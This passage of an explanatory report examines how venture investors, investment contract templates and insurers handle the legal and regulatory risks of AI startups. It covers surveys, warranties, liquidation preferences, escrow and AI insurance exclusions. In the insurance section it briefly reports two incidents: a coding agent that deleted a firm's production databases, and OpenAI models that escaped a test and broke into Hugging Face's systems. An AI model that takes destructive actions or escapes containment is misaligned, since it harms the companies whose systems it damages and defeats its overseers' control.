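| Hold websites liable for what users upload | 27% | 5% |

Opponents of the bills put the study into a lobbying packet, *Proposed legislation threatens our Internet ecosystem*, and advertised the last row on its front page as an 81% fall in interested investors. The percentage is correct, but the drop was 22 percentage points, from 27% to 5%. A startup needs only a few willing investors, and the most optimistic bidder often sets the price. According to the study, about 265,000 angels were active in the US in 2010, so 5% of them would still be about 13,000 people. A smaller pool of bidders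 would probably lower prices, though by much less than 81%.

The consultants also had the angels choose between hypothetical investments that differed in expected return, competition, the state of the economy and the law. They then used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each factor counted in those choices. The law accounted for 47% of the decision and the expected return for 20%. These percentages depend on the range of options offered, and stripping websites of their legal protection is a drastic change compared with an ordinary economic downturn.

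The same exercise implausibly implies that the angels would have wanted an extra return of 20 times their money, on top of the usual three, to accept liability for websites. An investor who expects to triple her money should accept a risk of total loss as high as 87% for a 23-fold return. Few people can have thought liability was that risky. More likely, many angels were expressing disapproval of the idea, with no money at stake.

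Google paid for the study and owned YouTube, which stood to lose from such a law. Keiretsu Forum, a network of angel investors, was the main source of respondents, and Matthew Le Merle, the lead author, had been its president. Neither fact makes the answers false, and the consultants discarded careless responses, including any that took less than five minutes. But the angels had their own reason to overstate their fears. They probably owned shares in companies that the bills would affect, and telling Congress's advisers that liability didn't matter might have encouraged Congress to expand it.

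In June 2011, more than fifty venture capitalists, including Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z, signed a letter to Congress warning that the PROTECT IP Act would "stifle investment in Internet services". Congress shelved the bill in early 2012, so nobody could check the prediction. Three of the signatories were from Founder Collective, which later invested in Suno despite its well-known copyright exposure. A firm can oppose new liability and still bet that a particular company will survive existing liability, so a warning like this is a poor guide to what its signatories will fund.

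### European venture firms and the AI Act

The closest equivalent for AI is a European study, *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022), which surveyed 15 venture firms and 113 startups in late 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, and few on low-risk ones. Asked how the high-risk category would affect their investment decisions, nine of the 15 venture firms said they would focus on low-risk startups and two said they would focus on high-risk ones, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon (Whittaker, in *EU AI Act*). Firms could choose more than one answer, and the other answers were that the category made no difference or that the firm had not yet studied it.

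The survey also covered price, which investors almost never mention publicly. Firms rated how a high-risk label would change a startup's valuation, on a scale from a significant increase to a significant decline. In the presentation slides, appliedAI, the Munich organisation that ran the survey, reports a significant decline in both valuation and the likelihood of investment for high-risk startups, and minor increases for low-risk ones. The firms thus said they would discount for regulation, but the scale had no percentages, so a "significant" decline could be 10% or 60%.

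Fifteen firms are too few to represent European venture capital, and only 60% of them had looked into the Act before the survey, and then only superficially. The questionnaire gave them a summary of the Act's costs and benefits and told them that about 38% of the startups surveyed expected to count as high-risk. The survey did not control for how well respondents understood the Act, as the report acknowledges. The report was not neutral either, since it recommends narrowing the high-risk category and appliedAI distributed the survey with national AI associations. Investors kept up the pressure after the Act became law. In June 2025, Sifted, a publication that covers European startups, ran a story headlined *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*.

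Not every European investor wanted less regulation. Herman Kienhuis, managing partner of Curiosity, a Dutch fund that specialises in AI, told Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) that his firm was "not shying away from high-risk applications", because compliance could be a selling point. Kienhuis had a commercial interest in this view, since Curiosity presents itself as a backer of responsible AI. But his point is reasonable. A hospital or bank may prefer a supplier that has passed an official assessment, and the cost of passing it keeps some competitors out.

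Only one answer in the survey described a decision the investor had already made. An anonymous investor reported having "flipped" a high-risk European startup to the US because of the risk of this kind of regulation. A flip puts a new American parent company on top of the existing business. The investor did not refuse to invest, and a flip offers limited protection. As Whittaker notes, the Act covers systems sold or put into service in the EU wherever the company is located, so a startup could escape it only by giving up its European customers.

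## How legal risk is written into investment contracts

Contracts are better evidence than interviews in one respect, because they settle in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Signed contracts are rarely public, but their templates are. According to *Venture Financing Process* (2024), a guide for startups by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, most rounds use forms from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US trade body. Its British counterpart, the BVCA (now called UK Private Capital), publishes an equivalent set. The templates show what lawyers expect investors and startups to negotiate over, but not the terms any particular investor got.

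### From term sheet to closing

A funding round starts with a term sheet, a short document that sets the valuation and the main rights. The investor's lawyers normally begin legal due diligence, their investigation of the company, only after both sides have signed the term sheet, while the full contracts are being drafted. The investor therefore agrees on a price before most of the legal investigation is done. The offer can account for a lawsuit that is already public. But if the lawyers later discover that the training data came from a pirate site, the investor must renegotiate the price, walk away, or ask for more protection in the contracts, which is usually the least awkward option.

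The law firm Orrick published a two-part guide to these investigations for German startups in April 2026. *Part 1* (2026) sorts the risks by training data, system and output, and *Part 2* (2026) lists questions founders should prepare for. The questions cover whether the company scraped its data, bought it or got it from users, whether it needed and obtained consent, which regulations apply to the product, and whether its output could infringe someone's rights. A startup that scraped the web two years ago may have no record of what it took, so Orrick advises founders to track their data sources from the beginning.

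The answers then go into the stock purchase agreement, mostly as representations and warranties (warranties for short). In these, the company states that certain facts are true, and the investor has a remedy if they are not. In NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024), the company warrants, among other things, that nobody is suing it, that it does not infringe other people's rights and that it obeys privacy law. It can list exceptions in a disclosure schedule attached to the contract.

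The exceptions often matter more than the warranties. A music startup that record labels have already sued will list the suit in its schedule of exceptions, so its warranty about litigation is true and the investor cannot complain about that suit later. The NVCA writes in a footnote that the purpose of the company's warranties is "primarily to create a mechanism to ensure full disclosure".

Writing problems down also creates a legal risk, however. Copyright owners who later sue can usually demand to see the schedule, and an entry admitting that the company copied books from a pirate site would help them argue that the infringement was wilful. Ramakrishnan had the same worry about safety tests. According to a note in the NVCA's older *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2020), some lawyers deliver the schedule separately from the contract so that the company does not have to publish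 it if it later lists on a stock exchange.

At the closing, when the money changes hands, the chief executive or president certifies that the warranties are true. If they are not, the investor can refuse to pay. This right adds little in most rounds because the parties usually sign and close on the same day, and any of them can back out until then.

### What the American template covers

The NVCA had added an optional clause on generative AI by April 2024. The company makes three promises in it:

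- it uses generative AI tools in line with their licence terms and the law;
- it has not typed trade secrets, confidential information or sensitive personal data into tools that learn from what users type;
- it has not used the tools to develop important intellectual property in a way that it believes would weaken its ownership.

These worries apply to companies that use ChatGPT, not those that build rivals to it. Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* explains the reason for the third promise. US copyright requires a human author, so a startup may not be able to claim copyright in what a model wrote for it.

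American investors have to rely on older clauses to cover training data. The most important is the warranty that no past or current "product or service or activity" of the company infringes anyone's intellectual property. The equivalent clause in the 2020 edition covered only products and services. The word "activity" also covers copying during training, even if nothing copied reaches a customer, although the drafters may not have had AI in mind.

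The value of this warranty to the investor depends on which of the drafters' two bracketed versions the parties use. In one, the company promises only that it knows of no infringement. In the other, that limit applies only to patents and trademarks, so the company promises outright that it has infringed no copyright. A developer that trained on unlicensed works can't know whether the outright promise is true, because the courts have not settled the fair use question. If the Supreme Court eventually holds that such training infringes, the outright promise will have been false when the company made it, even if the founders believed it. The promise limited to knowledge would probably still have been true if the founders had a lawyer's opinion that their training was fair use.

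Founders cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant, since the contract defines knowledge as what senior officers actually know after a reasonable investigation. The company must also disclose any unsolicited offer it has received to license someone else's rights. This could alert investors to a possible lawsuit, because a publisher may offer a licence before it sues.

Regulatory risk is covered less completely. The privacy warranty mentions laws on AI and automated decisions, but it covers only material breaches that the company knows about. The general promise to obey the law covers only federal and state law, and only violations that would seriously damage the business, so a breach of the EU's AI Act would fall outside it. Orrick thinks that anyone reading a promise of legal compliance from a company operating in Europe will take it to include European law. This argument is more convincing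 for the generative AI clause, which refers to "laws" without specifying a jurisdiction.

The October 2025 edition is stricter about national security. US rules that took effect that year restrict American investment in AI, chips and quantum computing linked to China, and limit foreign access to bulk personal data. According to *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, both the company and the investors now warrant that they do not fall under these rules. The investment rules bind the American investor directly, so limited liability does not protect the investor. The firm advises startups that may be exposed to resolve the issue before they start raising money. Investors are likely to refuse a deal over a breach of these rules, whereas they can accept a copyright suit if the price reflects it.

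### What the British template covers

The BVCA added AI warranties to the edition of its model documents that UK Private Capital's *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025) summarises. These warranties are much broader than the American clause. The comparison below follows the account of Orrick, a law firm in the working group that drafts the British forms.

| | US template (NVCA) | UK template (BVCA) |
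|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI tools that the company uses | All AI and machine learning |
| Training data | Only general clauses on infringement, privacy and compliance | Lawful collection, including web scraping; third-party licence terms; records of where the data came from |
| AI laws named | None in the AI clause | The EU's AI Act and data protection rules |
| Output | The company's ownership of what the tools produce | Accuracy, bias and harm |
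| Limit to what the company knows | Little room for one | Optional for compliance with AI laws |

Orrick considers the American warranties stricter but narrower. Their strictness is limited, however, because the promise about ownership depends on what the company "believes" and the optional word "material" softens the promise about licences and laws.

For an investor in a company that builds models, the British template is more useful because it requires the founders to explain how they got their data. But no developer could truthfully make some of its promises. According to Orrick, a company must warrant that its AI systems do not produce inaccurate or biased results, and every language model sometimes does. A founder can try to weaken the wording or list the known failures in the schedule. Orrick suggests that listing them may be the better use of time, because a founder who fights the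 clause may seem not to have thought about the problem. It also says the British drafters want warranties to give investors information about the company, as well as to allocate risk.

### What a false warranty is worth

An investor can claim damages by showing that a warranty was false, which is easier than proving fraud. The NVCA notes that under the main US securities-fraud rule a buyer must show that the seller knew the statement was false or meant to mislead, whereas an innocent mistake can breach a warranty. The warranties also survive the closing, usually with no agreed time limit, and the investor can rely on them even if its own lawyers suspected they were false.

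When a startup breaks a promise in an investment contract, the fund has trouble recovering its full loss from the company because it owns part of that company. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 20% of a startup, at a post-money valuation of $50 million. The startup has promised without qualification that it infringes no copyright. The promise turns out to be false, and with the liability included the company was worth only $30 million, so the fund's shares were worth $6 million. The fund claims the missing $4 million. If the company pays in cash, its value drops to $26 million and the fund's shares drop to $5.2 million. The fund then has $9.2 million in all, because it has borne a fifth of the $4 million payment itself.

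In theory, that still recovers $3.2 million of a $4 million loss. But the company would have to pay it from the $10 million that the fund had just invested to build the product, and the copyright owners want the same cash. If the company goes bankrupt, US law ranks a shareholder's claim for damages over the purchase of its shares below the claims of ordinary creditors, including the copyright owners. The warranty therefore protects the fund best against small legal problems and pays almost nothing if the problem is ruinous.

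The fund could ask for shares instead. If it held 20 of the company's 100 shares, another 20 would give it a third of a $30 million company, worth the $10 million it paid. The company would pay no cash, and the founders and other shareholders would bear the whole loss through dilution, as Clearview's shareholders did in its privacy settlement. A false warranty may be more useful as leverage for this kind of repricing than as grounds for a lawsuit. The 2020 NVCA notes warn that later investors might look for a broad warranty on which to "hang their hat" if they want to get out of an investment.

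Funds also have reasons not to sue that are unrelated to the company's cash. A partner of the fund often sits on the board of the company it would be suing, and founders tell one another which investors to avoid. The NVCA's drafters state that "venture investors do not expect to sue portfolio companies or their founders" over statements made in good faith. They add that shifting risk is the role of warranties in acquisitions.

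Only the company gives warranties in the NVCA template, but Orrick reports that in German rounds the founders typically give them as well. If a founder paid the $4 million in the example, the company would still be worth $30 million and the fund would have its full $10 million back. Few founders have $4 million outside their shares, however, so the judgment-proof problem applies to them too. Personal liability probably does more to make founders tell the truth than to compensate investors. A German founder who leaves a scraped dataset out of the schedule is risking personal savings, while an American founder who does the same is mostly risking the investors' money, unless the omission amounts to fraud.

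### Terms that can carry a discount

Warranties rarely pay out, so an investor who wants compensation for legal risk has to get it through the price or stronger rights. A lower price is the simplest way, but a larger liquidation preference can have the same effect.

Suppose the same fund pays $10 million for 20% of a startup. The startup has a 20% chance of selling for $200 million, a 30% chance of losing a court ruling and selling for $20 million after paying the claimants, and a 50% chance of being worth nothing. With an ordinary preference, the fund gets either its $10 million back or 20% of the sale price, whichever is more. It gets $40 million after the good sale and $10 million after the bad ruling, so its expected return is $11 million. If the preference is twice the investment, the fund gets $20 million after the bad ruling, and its expected return rises to $14 million.

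To reach $14 million with an ordinary preference, the fund would need 27.5% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $36 million. Doubling the preference is therefore worth as much to the fund as a 27% cut in the valuation, though newspapers would still report $50 million. The doubled preference also leaves the founders with nothing after the bad ruling.

A liquidation preference helps investors only if the company still has some value. If a court bans the product and the company becomes worthless, even a 2x preference pays nothing. The preference also doesn't matter after a great success, when an investor's 20% stake is worth more than the preference. Anti-dilution rights work in a similar middle range. They give earlier investors extra shares if the company later sells stock at a lower price, so if a lawsuit lowers the price of the next round, the founders bear more of the loss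 and the earlier investors bear less.

Orrick provides the closest to direct evidence that AI investors have used such terms. It reports that when the wave of AI deals began, investors and buyers often struggled to work out prices, so some deals included complicated price adjustments, anti-dilution terms and "layered liquidation preferences". Orrick attributes this to the difficulty of pricing a new market and does not mention lawsuits as a cause.

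### Paying in stages

Investors can also use a staged or "tranched" round, in which the fund pays part of the agreed sum at once and the rest only if the company reaches a milestone. In Foley & Lardner's example of a $10 million Series A, the investor pays $5 million at the first closing and $5 million when the company reaches a milestone such as $10 million in annual recurring revenue or approval from the US drug regulator. Drug startups have used this structure for years. The NVCA added wording for it to its model purchase agreement in October 2025 and presented the change as a way to make such deals more efficient.

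Foley & Lardner reports that staged payments are moving into earlier-stage technology deals, "particularly where go-to-market or regulatory risk is significant". This is the clearest statement from any of these law firms that investors are changing deal terms in response to regulatory risk. The firm calls its evidence anecdotal and does not single out AI.

In a copyright suit, the milestone could be a ruling that the company's training was fair use. If there is a 30% chance of a ruling that makes the company worthless, a fund that invests all $10 million at once has an expected loss of $3 million from that ruling. Investing half now and half only after a favorable ruling cuts this to $1.5 million. The fund also gets a stake in the company now, which it might lose the chance to buy if it waited for the ruling.

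A court ruling makes an awkward milestone for a staged investment. A fund and a founder could argue for months over whether a split decision like Judge Alsup's in the Anthropic case counted as a win, and Foley & Lardner says that disputes over staged payments are already rising. The company also can't control when the ruling comes. The case against Ross continued for years after the company shut down, and a startup that needs the second payment to pay its lawyers may lose because it can't fund its defense until the ruling. Mondaq's *Milestone Money* describes fallbacks that could help, such as partial funding, a 60-day grace period or a window for renegotiation, but they suit a missed sales target better than a case that may run for years.

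Staging also strengthens the warranties, because an optional term in the template requires them to be true in all material respects at the second closing. A lawsuit filed between closings could therefore release the investor from paying. The company may want the right to update its disclosure schedule, and the drafting notes have become more favourable to it on this point. The 2020 notes suggested letting investors refuse to pay if an update was not reasonably acceptable to them, while the 2024 notes suggest allowing this only if an update reveals something seriously damaging to the business.

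If the company reaches its milestone, the investor must make the second payment. The 2025 template includes an optional penalty that converts a defaulting investor's preferred shares into common stock, which removes the liquidation preference.

### When the company is sold

A breach of warranty can lead to substantial payments in an acquisition, because the sellers receive cash and leave. A buyer that owns the whole company would gain nothing by suing it, so the buyer claims against the former shareholders, including the venture funds. Baker McKenzie's *AI* (2024) says that buyers use warranties to get sellers to disclose known AI problems and to divide the risk of unknown ones.

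The clauses are correspondingly tougher. Baker McKenzie suggests having the company promise that it has all the rights it needs to use its training data and generate its output. Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts* describes a warranty that the company trained its model only on data it had permission to use, which most developers of large language models could not give. Ervine (2025), in *Reps & Warranties*, cites advice from the law firm Torys that the parties should consider whether the company's AI has harmed anyone or drawn complaints or threats of litigation.

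An ordinary warranty does not protect a buyer against a lawsuit that the company has already disclosed. The buyer can instead ask for a special indemnity, a promise by the sellers to cover losses from one named claim whether or not they disclosed it. To make sure the money is there, the buyer can hold back part of the price until the claim is resolved, often in an account run by a neutral third party.

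In a hypothetical acquisition, a buyer thinks a startup would be worth $200 million without its copyright suit. The buyer holds back $30 million of the price, and the sellers agree to cover losses from the suit up to that amount.

| Outcome of the suit | Buyer's estimate of the chance | Cost | From the held-back money | From the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company wins | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Settlement | 30% | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
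| Judgment | 20% | $80 million | $30 million | $50 million |

The buyer's expected cost from the suit is $22 million, so without protection it would pay at most $178 million. The indemnity lowers that expected cost to $10 million, so the buyer can offer $190 million, paying $160 million at closing and holding back $30 million.

If the sellers agreed with the buyer's odds, they would expect to lose $12 million of the held-back sum and end up with the same $178 million on average. If they were more optimistic and put the chance of a settlement at 15% and of a judgment at 5%, they would expect to lose only $4.5 million, making the offer worth $185.5 million to them. Holding money back therefore lets the two sides make a deal even when they disagree about how the case will turn out.

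A fund entitled to 20% of the proceeds could lose up to $6 million of its share. This is one of the few times a venture investor in a successful startup pays directly for a legal risk taken years earlier. The fund also has to wait for its money, which is a problem near the end of its ten-year life, and the sellers will press for an early release date. A two-year limit would be of little use against a copyright case as long as Ross's. Some buyers avoid the problem by not buying the company, as when Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

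### Price or disclosure?

None of these law firms gives figures for how often the terms appear. Day Pitney predicted in 2024 that investors would increasingly require AI warranties. This is plausible because most rounds start from the NVCA forms, according to Gunderson Dettmer, but the AI clause is optional and the guide does not cover how many investors keep it. In Britain, Norton Rose Fulbright's *Updates to the model documents* reports that commentators expected law firms to adopt the 2025 edition quickly because the previous one was already widely used. All these firms earn fees from negotiating such clauses, so they have some reason to emphasize how important the clauses are.

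Even an accurate count of large liquidation preferences or staged payments would not show that legal risk was the reason for them, because investors also ask for these terms when a company is short of cash or its founders insist on a high headline valuation. A useful study would compare the terms investors gave to startups with and without serious legal exposure, at the same stage and in the same year.

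On the present evidence, the warranties in a venture round mainly force disclosure. A startup that discloses its scraped data and its lawsuits has kept its promises and owes the investor nothing, so an investor who wants to be paid for those risks must negotiate a lower price or stronger rights. Disclosure can still affect what founders do, because a founder who expects to be asked where the data came from has a reason to keep records and perhaps to avoid pirate sites. How strong that reason is depends on whether a bad answer leads to worse terms, and the contracts leave that decision to the investor.

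## Insurance and customer indemnities

A startup can also pass some of its legal risk to an insurer, for a premium, or to a supplier, which may promise to cover claims about the model it provides. The startup, and so its shareholders, bear the rest. Insurers' decisions are also evidence about the size of the risk, because an insurer that charges too little for a class of policies will lose money on that class, while a venture fund that misjudges one lawsuit can still profit from its other companies.

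### Which policies cover AI claims

Startups usually buy several policies that each cover a different kind of loss, rather than a single AI policy, and an AI claim goes to whichever one fits. The first five rows below follow *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies*, which Gardner and Rubin, two partners at Gunderson Dettmer, wrote for startups. The last two are standard business policies.

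| Policy | What it covers | An AI claim it might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and omissions | Customers' losses when a product or service fails | A logistics tool gives a retailer wrong delivery dates |
| Cyber | Hacking, data breaches and some fraud | Intruders steal supplier contracts from a factory's AI system |
| Intellectual property | Infringement claims | A copyright owner sues over a teaching tool's training data |
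| Bias and discrimination | Claims of unfair treatment | A lender's model charges minority applicants more |
| Regulatory investigation | The cost of responding to an inquiry | A privacy regulator examines an AI marketing firm |
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation | A chatbot's advice leads a user to injure himself |
| Directors and officers | Claims against the company's leaders | Shareholders allege that the founders hid a lawsuit |

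Gardner and Rubin think most of these risks are old ones that AI makes larger. They stress errors and omissions cover because a faulty product can cost a customer far more than the customer paid for it. Startups usually cap what they can owe under a contract. US courts often enforce these caps between businesses, even for negligence, so the two lawyers go too far when they warn that a cap does not apply to negligence. Still, a founder cannot be certain that a court will enforce one.

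Standard general liability insurance covers copyright infringement only in a company's own advertising, so a startup needs a separate intellectual property policy to cover suits over training data. Insurers will not cover a lawsuit that has already begun, and California law bars them from paying for a policyholder's wilful wrongdoing. A startup that knowingly downloaded pirated books might therefore be unable to collect even if it had bought an intellectual property policy.

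It is often unclear which insurance policy should pay for a loss caused by AI. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL described four typical AI losses: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. AXA XL said each would involve different policies but did not specify which, according to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026). *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) raises the same question about PocketOS, a software firm whose production databases a coding agent deleted in April 2026. Such a claim can depend on the definition of one word, because a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what an AI agent does with its own access.

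The most cited picture of the gaps is a grid that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted from work by the broker Aon. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded". That count doesn't by itself show that insurers are withdrawing, though CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from a Washington think tank, treats it as evidence that they are. Each kind of policy is meant to cover only some risks, and a cyber policy isn't expected to cover physical injuries. If exactly one policy covered each of the 14 risks in full, the grid would still show 98 exclusions. The more worrying finding is that some of the risks are not covered by any policy.

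### Cover for the largest developers

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the two best-known AI startups were underinsured. According to Dey's summary for Reuters, OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. Another person said the figure was significantly lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover was far too small for the copyright claims OpenAI faced. Reuters could not verify the report. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said on the record that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

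The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic was already paying part of its settlement with authors from its own funds. OpenAI had considered self-insurance, setting aside its own money for losses instead of buying a policy, and had discussed forming a captive, an insurance company owned by its only customer. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared these plans with the $60 billion raised by OpenAI and $32 billion by Anthropic. Even the disputed $300 million was only 0.5% of what OpenAI's investors had put in.

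Shareholders still bear the risk when a company insures itself through a captive. If a developer puts $500 million into one and then pays a $400 million judgment from it, its shareholders are $400 million poorer, just as if the company had paid from its bank account. A captive can still be useful because it keeps the money from being spent on chips, can bring tax benefits, and can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The company must also estimate its expected losses, and an investor could ask to see that estimate.

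New investors should pay less if part of their money will go to existing legal claims. Suppose a developer would be worth $100 billion without lawsuits and expects to pay $2 billion to settle them. Investors who put in $10 billion should value the company at $98 billion before their investment, or $108 billion after it. If they agree to a post-money valuation of $110 billion, they bear part of the settlement without getting a lower price in return. The Financial Times story gave investors a good reason to make this calculation, but it contained no evidence about whether they did.

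A year later, Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before listing its shares, that perhaps no single insurer, nor "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). These warnings fit Trout's estimate that commercial insurers could cover about $20 billion at most, although companies put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, and warning about a remote event does them little harm.

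Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing also showed that insurance had not fully paid for the settlement with the authors and that directors' and officers' cover was becoming more expensive. This rising cost is the closest the filing comes to showing how insurers price the company's risks, though companies usually pay more for this cover when they list because public shareholders sue more often.

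Anthropic can now insure itself against ordinary lawsuits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so its $1.5 billion settlement amounted to about 1% of its cash. A startup with $10 million in the bank needs an insurer to survive a claim that Anthropic could treat as an ordinary expense.

### Exclusions since 2025

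Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and so covered AI-related losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found they were paying for hacking losses under policies that had not been priced for them. Insurers then excluded cyber losses and sold cyber insurance separately. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the same to happen with AI, but faster.

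An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, issued three for generative AI in 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation.
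- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers finished products and completed work.

All three forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A chatbot startup's whole product fits that definition. With CG 40 47 attached, the startup's policy would still pay if a visitor slipped in the office, but not if the chatbot injured a user. The forms matter less for copyright suits over training, which general liability policies seldom covered anyway.

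Some insurers have proposed broader wording. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. A plaintiff who wants an insurer to pay the damages would then have a reason to leave AI out of the complaint. Proving that AI was involved may also be hard. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) gives the example of a cyberattack in which nobody can tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

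It is unclear how many policies contain these clauses. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. Insurers that win approval don't have to use the exclusions. AIG, for instance, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force by August 2026, but one record could affect ten customers or ten thousand. Rosanes adds that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaces the lost cover. Companies must look for it among specialists.

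Insurance brokers have opposed blanket AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a blanket exclusion would create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said insurers had seen "very limited claim activity to date". His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be one cause among several, so nobody can separate it from the rest of a loss (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by placing insurance, so it has a commercial reason to want broad cover, but Studer's argument is sound for a company that uses AI throughout its work.

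CSIS challenges the lack of concern about claims, citing a 978% rise in the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. However, a cumulative count can only rise, and this one started near zero. Many of the largest suits are also against developers with little insurance, so insurers may receive few claims despite the number of lawsuits.

Insurance exclusions also affect startups through their customers. A hospital whose policy no longer covers generative AI will want its AI supplier to carry the risk or show proof of insurance. CSIS argues that for most businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. That claim is still untested because most existing policies cover AI by default.

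On July 10, 2026, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting insurance exclusions for AI agents, which act on their own. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies had no contract at the time, so Hugging Face had no promise to enforce. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing for community defences, but according to CSIS, OpenAI had not agreed.

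### Specialist insurers

A few insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. CSIS profiles most of them.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | A model that performs worse than promised | Insurer and customer agree a target for accuracy or errors |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
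| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer; tied to a security and reliability standard |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits against companies that deploy generative AI | The claim must arise while the policy is in force |
| AXA XL (since October 2024) | Data poisoning, infringement, fines under the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or run their own models |

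Older insurers are adding AI to their existing policies. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask standard questions about how a customer governs its AI before offering cover. Venture funds are also backing new companies that price AI risk. AIUC has raised $40 million (Neely, *AIUC $40m*, 2026). Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026).

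A $50 million policy would have paid about 3% of the authors' settlement. A startup worth $30 million has little reason to buy that much cover to protect itself, because of the judgment-proof problem. If it does, the reason is usually that a large customer may refuse to sign without it.

Published prices are scarce. Gardner and Rubin list factors that raise a premium, such as revenue, past claims and work in healthcare or finance, but give no figures. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would accept a premium at least 10% higher for explicit cover of generative AI. On a $50,000 premium, an extra 10% is $5,000. An insurer that charged $5,000 for $5 million of cover would break even, before its own expenses, only if no more than one customer in a thousand made a full claim each year. Buyers may be willing to pay more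 than an extra 10%, but the survey doesn't show that insurers could cover their costs.

### Sparse data and correlated losses

Insurers set premiums from past claims. Suppose an insurer has sold 500 one-year AI policies and paid one claim of $10 million. Its best guess at the yearly chance of a claim is 0.2%, which makes the expected loss $20,000 per policy. But one claim in 500 is statistically compatible with a true chance anywhere between about 0.005% and 1.1%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from about $500 to $110,000. The insurer will either charge well above $20,000 or refuse to sell.

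Past claims may also mislead because AI products change each year. According to CSIS, a survey of 144 participants in Lloyd's, the London insurance market, found that their answers rested mostly on opinion and that underwriters collected little data on how customers used AI. Insurers have even less information about the most capable models. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted users, for example, insurers could not test what an attacker might do with it.

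CSIS illustrates the uncertainty with AI losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot misinformed a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It wrongly attributes all of them to systems that generate false content. Anthropic settled over pirated books, and the engineering firm Arup's $25 million loss came from a deepfake fraud. An insurer that sorted claims by cause would find a narrower range in each group, but would have far fewer claims from which to set a price.

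The larger problem is that many customers can suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it expects ten claims a year, and $20 million in reserves will fall short less than once in 500 years. Suppose instead that all the customers use the same model, and a defect in it has a 1% yearly chance of causing a claim from every one of them. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserves to pay the claims if that happens.

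Those reserves cost money, because the insurer's owners could earn a return on them elsewhere. If that return is 8% a year, the insurer with independent claims must collect $10 million for expected losses and $1.6 million for reserves, or $11,600 per policy. The insurer whose customers all depend on one model must collect $90 million, or $90,000 per policy. Customers who know their chance of a claim is 1% will not pay $90,000 to cover $1 million. Kalinich made the same point when he told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford one provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

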